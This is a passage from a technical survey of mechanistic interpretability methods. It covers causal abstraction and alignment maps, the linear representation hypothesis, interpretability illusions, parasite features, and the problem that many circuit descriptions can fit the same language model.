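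This failure counts slightly in favour of the intervention test. A map of limited size distinguished the three-gate algorithm from the first-object algorithm, and the result matched what information is readily available in the network. But nobody knows how large a map would need to be for the difference to disappear, and the three-gate algorithm had already scored more than 80% on random weights with a map of the same kind.

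The other failure occurred when the test set used new names. In the main experiment, the training and test sets had shared names but no stories. With entirely different names, even the complex maps found no alignment in the randomly initialised model with 410 million parameters. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map fairly well. The maps for random weights had apparently relied on particular names, whereas the trained model treats names more uniformly, which a map can exploit.

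Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that can do the task from one that can't, which the ordinary test had failed to do. It doesn't show which algorithm the trained model uses, because the researchers tried only one algorithm on this task, and a rival might also have passed with new names.

Geiger and colleagues draw a different lesson from these experiments, writing that Sutter and colleagues found suitable interventions "strikingly difficult" to identify and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. That is true for the first-object algorithm but not for the other results, in which reversible networks reached nearly perfect accuracy in every layer of the trained network for the pairs task and in randomly initialised language models of every size tested.

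The maps were sometimes hard to train, though a few million examples and a single graphics processor were enough for most of them. For the random model with 31 million parameters, the error barely changed between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly. The two smallest models needed higher numerical precision. In a check on five other training runs of the largest model, one model learned the task, but even a complex map failed to align it with the algorithm. The researchers attribute this to poor training of the map.

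The learned maps also differ from the map in the proof, which is a table of answers and gives no answers for inputs outside it. The learned maps worked on new stories and, for the trained model, on new names. Sutter and colleagues say they don't know what makes the maps generalize. The experiments therefore add to the theorem by showing that the practical version of the test can also go wrong, even with maps much simpler than the theorem needs.

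### Accuracy against complexity

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Restricting alignment maps to linear ones keeps the test from being trivial, but risks missing variables that the network stores in a more complicated form. Allowing any map would catch those variables, but every algorithm for the task would then pass. A compromise would be to accept a more complex map only if it raises accuracy by some threshold, but there is no principled way to set that threshold.

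For the largest Pythia model, the choice of map determines when the model counts as implementing the name-order algorithm. It does so before it has learned anything if an eight-layer map is acceptable, but only from about the time it learns the task if maps must be linear. The second account is much more believable. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't formalize it. They also point out that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. In their later work on parasite features, they found that linear maps can also produce misleading matches.

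Each kind of map assumes something about how a network stores its variables. The identity map assumes that variables occupy separate neurons, and the linear map assumes that they occupy separate directions. When we compare maps, a high score for one supports its assumption only if we have an independent reason to trust that map's scores.

Researchers had much the same argument about probes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal states. If it succeeds, the states carry information about the property. But a powerful probe may memorize the answers or compute the property itself, and a weak one may miss information that is present in a complicated form.

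Several groups proposed remedies. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) suggested testing how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels, to see how much of its success could be memorization. In 2020, Tiago Pimentel, who also helped prove the theorem, and colleagues argued for reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead of settling on a single probe. The same year, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how short a description of the labels can be, given the network's states, which penalizes a probe that needs a lot of effort to succeed. Others trained probes without labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of this resolved the dispute.

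The proof implies that when the map is unrestricted, interventions can't establish that a network uses information rather than merely containing it, even though a swap that changes the answer seems to show this. Reading a variable from the proof's coordinates is like using an arbitrarily powerful probe, and translating back after a swap amounts to choosing the answer.

The remedies for probes also apply to alignment maps, with the same weaknesses. Aryaman Arora and colleagues have applied Hewitt and Liang's check to interventions. The check can expose a map that would fit anything, but it wouldn't necessarily help researchers choose between two sensible algorithms that both do better than the arbitrary one. A curve of accuracy against complexity would show that the name-order algorithm needs a non-linear map in the untrained model, while a linear map is nearly enough in the trained one. Researchers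 would still have to decide what accuracy, at what complexity, counts as implementing the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. They would restrict the map to linear functions where there is reason to think that the variables are stored linearly. Otherwise, they expect researchers to have to weigh accuracy against complexity without a rule.

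## Whether restricting the mappings solves the problem

Most researchers who search for alignment maps allow only rotations or other linear maps. They usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their activations. In the simplest case, a concept has one direction, and moving the state along it changes the concept's value. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can find any variable the network has with a linear map, and allowing non-linear maps only adds ways to get a wrong map.

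### The case for linear maps

The main argument for the hypothesis is that each unit begins by taking a weighted sum of earlier activations, so one step is enough to read a variable stored along a direction. If the network stored the variable in a more complicated form, later layers would have to decode it first.

Linearity also limits how much of the computation the map can do itself. In the pairs task, the inputs determine whether the first pair matches, but no weighted sum of them gives the answer. The matching pairs (0,0) and (1,1) average to (½,½), and so do the differing pairs (0,1) and (1,0), so no straight line separates the two groups. One layer later in the hand-built network, H1 + H2 is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing one. A linear map can therefore extract the comparison only after the network has computed it, whereas a non-linear map could compute it from the inputs.

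There is considerable evidence that networks store many concepts roughly this way. The classic example is word vectors, where the step from "queen" to "king" runs nearly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measured how parallel such steps are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A classifier trained to recognize shapes only on red objects makes more mistakes on blue ones as the cosine falls. In a network they trained on images of simple shapes, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

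They also solved a simplified case exactly. For a two-layer network without non-linear functions, learning about objects that vary in shape and colour, the cosine for shape ends at

(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x compares how much the inputs vary with particular combinations of shape and colour to how much they vary with shape alone, and ν_y does the same for the outputs the network should learn. The cosine ends at about 0.67 if both are 0.2, and at 1 if either is zero. So storage can be more or less linear, depending on the data. Yang and colleagues also proved that in very wide networks two common non-linear functions make concept directions less parallel, and they found signs of the same effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4.

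Some small networks don't give each variable its own direction. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state, to repeat the sequence they had read. The larger networks used linear representations. The smallest ones stored each position at a different order of magnitude, in layers like an onion's. Similarly, the number 3.72 holds a 3, a 7 and a 2 on a single axis, and we have to subtract the 3 before we can read the 7. No linear map could put these variables in separate subspaces. The interventions that worked were still tightly restricted, since they relied on a learned scaling factor for each position. The onion networks therefore give us reason to doubt that linear maps are always the right restriction, but much less reason to give up restrictions.

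### Black and white, or mine and the opponent's

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board and turn over discs they have trapped. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% when trained on a network with random weights. When the researchers altered the activations in a way that changed the probe's output for a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. This suggested that the network represented the board in a non-linear form.

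Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels so that each disc belonged either to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes now got about 99% of the squares right. Pushing the network's state along a probe's direction was enough to flip a disc on its internal board and change its predicted moves as expected.

The two results are compatible. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then the product mp, which is +1 for black and −1 for white.

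| Player to move (p) | Owner of the disc (m) | m × p | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | Player to move (+1) | +1 | Black |
| Black (+1) | Opponent (−1) | −1 | White |
| White (−1) | Player to move (+1) | −1 | White |
| White (−1) | Opponent (−1) | +1 | Black |

A disc is black exactly when m and p are equal, which is the same comparison as in the pairs task. If the network stores m and p along separate directions, a linear probe can't recover the colour, and a non-linear probe succeeds because it multiplies m and p itself. If the network had stored colour instead, the linear probe for ownership would have failed.

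So "the network stores the board linearly" is a claim about both the network and a choice of variables. A researcher whose linear map fails can either allow a more complicated map or redefine the variables, and the accuracy scores give no reason to prefer one over the other. If we can redefine the variables freely, allowing only linear maps excludes very little, because we can move the complicated part of any map into the variables' definitions. Geiger and colleagues similarly write that an algorithmic description helps to carve a system into causally relevant variables in the first place.

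The rules of Othello give a reason to prefer ownership to colour. The network must predict moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when it refers to one's own discs and the opponent's, but needs two versions when it refers to black and white.

### A swap through a dormant pathway

A swap can succeed for the wrong reason even with sensible variables and a linear map. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and demonstrates it with a tiny network. The network copies its input x to two hidden units, h1 and h3, and leaves a third, h2, at zero. Its output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x.

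The signal travels through h3. h1 is disconnected because nothing uses its value. h2 is dormant because it is zero on every input but would change the output if something activated it. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What we swap | h1, h2, h3 afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

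The last swap gives exactly the same output as the genuine one without changing h3. The base and source differ by 4 along h1. Swapping along the diagonal changes h2 by half of that difference, and the output weight then doubles the change. Swapping h1 or h2 alone has no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task of identifying the indirect object. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and heads in later layers use it to choose the other name. A block of 3,072 neurons between these two groups of heads contributes very little, yet distributed alignment search found a direction in it that seemed to carry the position. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7% on average, but swapping the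 entire block increased it by 8%.

The block's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the ineffective part from the direction, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The direction they found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. When they removed the corresponding part from this direction, the reduction was still 127.5%.

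The labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on how we divide the network. Makelov and colleagues point out that if we rotate the hidden layer of their tiny network, the illusory direction can take over the role of h3. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. That seems a fair reason to reject the rotation, but it comes from the network's architecture, not from the swaps.

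Several inventors of distributed alignment search disputed the whole diagnosis. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. They also argued that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later weights map to zero, since nothing forces a network to keep its representations out of those directions.

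The GPT-2 results partly support the reply. Removing the ineffective part weakened even the direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. The share of swaps that changed the model's answer fell from 74.8% to 63.1%. Having an ineffective part therefore doesn't prove that a direction is an illusion. The evidence against the direction in the neuron block is that removing its ineffective part eliminated most of its effect, and that swapping the whole block had no similar effect.

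### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps can mislead without using any disconnected directions. Their argument starts from what a linear map does when it swaps one variable:

new state = base + [r · (source − base)] w

The map reads the variable along the direction r and writes it along the direction w. In a rotation, r and w are the same. Other linear maps only need r · w to equal 1, so they can read one thing and write another. Suppose one axis of a plane records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the other axis controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Take r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 5). Copying the variable from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence reads a difference of 2 on the first axis and moves the state by 10 on the second, which may be enough to make the verb plural. If both subjects have the same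 gender, the difference is zero and the verb doesn't change. Copying therefore makes gender appear to control verb number, although the model never connects the two. Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature.

They proved that an invertible linear map can always do this if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction, relative to the spread within each group. A rotation can do it too, but because it can't amplify the difference, the inputs must lie further out along the first direction than the states normally reach along the second, by at least the margin needed to change the output. Allowing only rotations therefore makes parasites harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

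The first experiment used a rule that no competent model of English should follow, with singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The map, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, was trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, swaps with this map made the verb follow the subject's gender more consistently than swaps with a rotation alone.

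Results in other models varied. In Qwen2-1.5B, the map's best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 13 for the rotation and 12 for the more flexible map. The researchers suggest that rotations may be finding parasites there too. In another test on Llama-3.1-8B, they made a sentence's topic control its sentiment. Whether the topic was food or entertainment changed the odds of "positive" against "negative" by a factor of about 37, even though the adjectives stayed the same.

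Nobody would seriously propose these variables, but a benchmark for interpretability methods had included the carried one in two-digit addition as something Llama might really compute. The slightly more flexible map could find it, although rotations couldn't. Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the supposed carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and it worked every time, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. It is hard to believe that Llama has a variable for adding 3 whenever the units digits sum to more than 9, so the success with 10 is weak evidence for a carry variable.

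The deletion test supported the same conclusion. Removing the map's two dimensions lowered Llama's performance by only about 0.3 percentage points, and removing random pairs of dimensions did not lower it on average.

They also moved states to points across the plane they had found with the map and recorded the outputs. For the parasites, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their outputs. This check is useful and takes little extra work once the map is trained.

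Diagnosing a parasitic feature still requires knowledge from outside the map. A feature is parasitic only if the directions it joins are causally unrelated, and Sutter and colleagues define this informally. We know that English verbs don't agree with the subject's gender, but we may not have such knowledge about a variable inside a less familiar computation. Finding a parasitic feature also doesn't prove that the model lacks the variable in question, since Llama might store the carry in some non-linear form.

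### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction to show what could happen without it. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) think interpretability needs a similar warning. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews into a version of the language model BERT with random weights, and a simple probe still predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

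They propose running every method on a random network with the same architecture and treating that result as the null hypothesis. A finding about the trained network has to be stronger than the result from the random one. When they applied such a test to probes, it eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. For narrower questions, the control can instead be a network with a single block reset or a copy from partway through training.

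Comparison with a random network would expose the non-linear maps that fitted untrained language models almost perfectly. It wouldn't have settled the Othello question, because the non-linear probe for colour did much better on the trained network than on a random one. It would probably also miss the false carry in Llama, which depends on a direction that raises or lowers the model's answer. A network that has never learned to add is unlikely to have such a direction. A better control there is to test an absurd variable, such as the carry that adds 3, on the same trained model.

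Méloux and colleagues themselves consider the random network a low bar. They distinguish two reasons why several explanations can fit. The data may be too weak to distinguish the candidates, in which case restricting the candidates helps. The network may also contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. Restricting the maps then does little, and researchers need more targeted interventions.

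### What counts as setting a variable

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue to introduce a more basic difficulty. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia answers that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until one leaves A unchanged, and she concludes that she was right. No result could have proved her wrong, because she counted an action as the right intervention only when it had the predicted effect.

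They proved that this circular rule follows from four conditions that all sound reasonable:

- An action that has the effects of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An intervention creates no new dependencies between variables.

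Under the circular rule, every causal model that fits passive observations also passes every experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues add that causal abstraction usually just postpones the question of how to define an intervention, because it defines interventions on the high-level model through interventions on a lower-level one, which then need a definition too.

They make an exception for neural networks, where it is clear what setting a neuron's activation means. But the exception doesn't cover the variables of a high-level description. Many different changes to thousands of activations might count as "setting B1 to 0". The alignment map determines which one does, and distributed alignment search trains the map so that the algorithm's predictions come true. This is uncomfortably close to what Sofia did. Testing a frozen map on new inputs helps, as it does against Copeland's objection. Restricting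 the mappings also helps, because it limits the changes that may count.

To avoid the problem, Jørgensen and colleagues consider counting only the simplest action that gives the variable its value. They illustrate this with someone who chooses among six positions, 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions give a reward and even ones a penalty. A model that records only left or right predicts that going left brings a reward two times out of three. If the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three positions at random, the model is correct. If the simplest way is the shortest walk, the person always ends up at position 2 and gets the penalty, so the model is wrong. They insist that the measure of simplicity must come from outside the model under test.

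Preferring linear maps makes claims about a network easier to refute, and it was enough to pick out the right algorithm in networks that researchers had trained to use known variables. But a high score under a linear map supports a description only to the extent that we have some other reason to expect the network to encode that variable along a direction in that place. That reason could be evidence that later layers use the direction, or that the network gets worse at the task without it. In the Othello case, both the swaps and the rules of the game support disc ownership as a variable. The deletion test could have provided such a reason for Llama's carry, but it didn't.

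## Experiments that count how many descriptions fit

In a small enough network, we can list every candidate description and count how many meet a set of criteria, instead of searching for individual rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks of about ten units trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics. A set of criteria has a non-identifiability problem when it fails to single out one description.

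### Listing every description of a tiny network

The first example from Méloux and colleagues is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. They searched it in the two ways that interpretability researchers usually do.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers tested each possible part of the network by deleting everything else, and kept the parts that still gave every answer correctly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, using a cut-off to turn the neuron's activations into zeros and ones. The labels are consistent if each gate, applied to the values of the neurons that feed into it, gives the labeled neuron's own value.

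The other strategy is to propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network, as distributed alignment search does. The researchers took a formula for XOR and tried to match its intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They accepted a match only if its interchange-intervention accuracy was perfect. They learned no rotations, so they did not use the very flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

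The network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the other strategy, they tried only two formulas. Both passed, with a combined 159 perfect matches.

These descriptions don't all disagree to the same degree. Méloux and colleagues list the results for another XOR network of the same size in more detail. Four of the 56 formulas they tried on it passed, including these two:

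- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

Both formulas fit the same two neurons, but with opposite labels. One neuron records that both inputs are 1 under one formula and that they are not both 1 under the other. The other neuron's labels are reversed in the same way. No experiment on the network could favour either formula.

Starting from circuits produced a more serious disagreement in the same network. One circuit has four hidden neurons, which we can call N, R, P and Q, and 24 consistent interpretations. Two of these interpretations give the hidden neurons identical labels:

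- N is 1 when at most one input is 1.
- R is 1 when neither input is 1.
- P is 0 when N is 1 and R is 0, and 1 otherwise.
- Q is 1 when N or R is 1.

They differ only about the last step. In one, the output is "not P", and in the other it is "Q and not P".

| Input | N | R | P | Q | Not P | Q and not P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
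| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1), with Q copied from (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both algorithms compute XOR correctly, because P and Q are never both 0 in an ordinary run. If we copy Q from (1,1) into a run on (0,1), one algorithm predicts an output of 1 and the other predicts 0. The consistency check covers only ordinary runs, so both algorithms passed it, but an interchange intervention would eliminate at least one.

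As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for formulas rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. The circuit figures are undercounts because the search skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network.

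Training a network on several functions at once lowered the counts, at least up to four functions, as we would expect if a network that does more has fewer unused parts. This is a small reason to hope that fewer descriptions will fit large models, which do many things. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

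These totals overstate the number of real rivals. Méloux and colleagues call two descriptions incompatible if they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that rule, the two XOR formulas with reversed labels count as incompatible, even though choosing one over the other changes nothing about the network.

### Second circuits in language models

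A language model has too many possible circuits to list. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and almost any subset of them is a candidate. Researchers can instead find one circuit, then search again in a way that discourages finding the same one.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, penalized each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, they found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections that shared only 96. Each gave the right name every time, even with all other connections set to zero. Over 20 searches, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

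Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active at the same time when the model runs normally, but their own results leave room for doubt. When they deleted one of the two circuits and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, although more than nine-tenths of the other circuit remained. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share are essential, or the remaining circuit works only when much of the model is switched off. A circuit that can do a task by itself may not be what does the task in the whole network.

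A small group of neurons is easier to search completely. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons for each of 10 or 11 two-step questions per model and tested all 4,096 subsets. One question asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The three models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, answer "Scar". Copying in the 12 neurons' activations from a question about the main character changes the answer to "Simba". Copying four neurons' activations was enough in one model, and seven and eight in the others.

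Across all three models, copying the full group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. Those 17 included 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, but only 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. This pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, but it is plausible because many small changes can reverse a weak preference. Some of the multiplicity therefore comes from how we define success.

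### Different circuits that do the same work

Two circuits with few connections in common may carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their word-copying task, the model reads five random words and a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and should produce the sixth. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common.

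They drew the words from four frequency bands and a mixed set, and extracted three circuits for each, 75 in total. The extraction method, ACDC, replaces the signal on a connection with one from a scrambled input and discards the connection if the output barely changes.

Circuits from different bands looked different, but in the largest model, repeating the search with new words in the same band changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band. Pairs of circuits from different bands shared 37% of the connections found in either circuit, while pairs from the same band shared 39%.

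Makou and colleagues then checked whether the differences affected what the circuits did. They took the connections that appeared in every condition and added those found for only one band. The accuracy gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band where the added connections were found. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Interchange interventions on these models gave a similar result. Copying the state at the final position from one band's prompt to another's made the model produce the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

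Finding no differences is weak evidence unless the method can detect differences that exist, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task whose first symbol determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, separate deletions confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models again found different circuits whose connections helped across frequency bands.

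The copying circuits aren't completely interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were 72% accurate on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They leave open whether the model has several independent pathways or whether the search keeps selecting different parts of one redundant pathway.

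Some ways of testing a circuit can hide all this. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit contains any of them. When Makou and colleagues did so, the accuracy of the connections common to all bands rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, because the test restored connections that the search had discarded.

### Circuits under different analytic choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) held the model and the task fixed and varied the analysis. Mahale's practical question was whether a company could use a circuit in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, which would make sense only if a second competent analyst reached a compatible account.

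Mahale studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices, taking every option from published work:

- the objective used to find important connections
- the method of disabling a connection
- the way of corrupting the input
- the metric for scoring a circuit
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the version of the prompt
- the random sample of prompts

One of the objectives did not run, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, so the results cover the other 7,561. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how large the circuit is.

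Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, with 41%, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next, with 28%, described a small one mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Fixing the scoring metric, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the disagreement rate only to 59%.

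Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the disagreement rate fell to 27%. The rate was 38% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the searches do find something about the model.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale offers these results as a reply to Makou and colleagues. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. Pairs of circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

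This is weaker evidence of a conflict than it looks. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but they don't correct for chance. The copying circuits in these models had average accuracies of 88% to 96%. If errors were independent, two circuits that are each 88% accurate would agree on about 79% of examples, and two that are each 96% accurate would agree on about 92%. Their kappa may therefore have been close to zero too. Two circuits can share a computation and still make different errors if each has lost different connections that help with hard examples.

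The studies also compare circuits of very different quality. In the four larger Pythia models, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the band it came from. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections. Average accuracy rose with circuit size from 51%, which is close to guessing between two names, to 95%. When two circuits both perform near chance, their disagreement is weak evidence about how the full model gets the answer right.

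The search methods may explain part of this. Mahale used methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients. When Makou and colleagues tried such a method at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, it recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models.

The two studies mostly measure different things. Makou and colleagues found that fairly accurate circuits for a narrow task do much the same work despite having different connections. Mahale found that an analyst's account of a circuit depends heavily on the settings, some of which produce poor circuits. Neither study settles whether accurate circuits found by different methods in GPT-2 carry out the same computation. Applying the transfer tests and swaps to Mahale's most accurate circuits would be a good way to find out.

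Mahale regards the "early layers" and "late layers" statements as contradictory. They do contradict each other if both are claims about where GPT-2 does the task. But *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a circuit depends on the estimation procedure as well as the model, so both statements can be true if they are read as reports of what two procedures extracted.

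### When descriptions differ only in wording

To decide whether two descriptions really differ, we need a criterion that doesn't depend on how they are written. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose that two descriptions are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The formal version measures the distance between the two sets of implementations, defined as the largest gap between any network in either set and the closest network in the other. The descriptions count as equivalent if this distance is zero or small enough.

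The two XOR formulas with reversed labels pass this test. If a network implements one formula, swapping 0 and 1 in the labels of the intermediate variables gives an implementation of the other. "Not P" and "Q and not P" fail it, because a network whose output ignores Q can implement the first but not the second.

How many different descriptions we count depends on which alignment maps we allow. If we allow every map, nearly all algorithms for a task are equivalent, by Sutter and colleagues' theorem. If we don't even allow swapping 0 and 1, the two XOR formulas count as different descriptions.

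Nobody can examine every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples:

1. Take two networks and make a variant of one by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Check whether the variant's states are closer to those of its original or to those of the other network, where "closer" means easier to convert by a linear map.
3. Repeat this many times, making variants of both networks.

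The score is near 1 if the variants are closer to their own originals only about half the time, which means the networks are indistinguishable in this respect. It is 0 if the variants are always closer to their own originals.

They tested the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task and generated 100 networks for each. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and two look for duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 when compared with each other, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.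 This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

This method is limited as a way of choosing between descriptions because, to make the variants, we must already know which components don't matter, which brings back the uncertainty about circuits. It also compares networks rather than descriptions, so to compare two descriptions of a single network, we would first have to build networks known to implement each description, as Sun and Toneva did for their six algorithms.

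### Rivals that predict different behaviour

Whether it matters that several descriptions fit can depend on our purpose. If we want to know how a Pythia model copies words, it may not matter which of several overlapping circuits we study, but it does matter if we plan to disable the behaviour. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three connections that identified the indirect object with 86.7% accuracy. Deleting any one of the three from the full model changed almost nothing, but deleting any two cut accuracy to about 31%. Someone who tested the connections one at a time would conclude that none mattered.

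In other cases the circuits differ because the computations differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on other variants. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. A description based on one template may therefore make wrong predictions about another. Explaining how the model does such a task requires several descriptions, each for its own kind of input.

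Descriptions are hardest to choose between when they agree on every input we have. Suppose a network decides whether a list of three numbers is a rearrangement of 1, 2 and 3, and we have only given it lists made up of those numbers. An algorithm that sorts the list and checks whether the result is (1, 2, 3) gives the same answer on all of them as one that looks for duplicates. On the list (1, 2, 4), the sorting algorithm answers "no", but the other answers "yes" because it finds no duplicates.

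## The argument for choosing the description that explains best

We need a reason other than fit to choose between the sorting algorithm and the duplicate-finding one before trying (1, 2, 4). One proposal is to choose the description that would best explain the network's behaviour.

People often pick the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true, and infer that it is the most likely to be true. Someone who finds wet grass in the morning concludes that it rained, because rain would explain it best, although a sprinkler could also have wet the grass. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) traces the idea to Charles Sanders Peirce, who called the step from an effect to a supposed cause "abduction", and to Gilbert Harman, who popularized the term "inference to the best explanation" in 1965.

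For neural networks, the argument goes like this:

1. Many descriptions pass the mapping test for the same network.
2. Passing makes it true that the network implements the description, but the description may still explain very little.
3. People want a description mainly for cases that they haven't tested.
4. Simplicity, breadth and similar features are signs that a description will hold in those cases.
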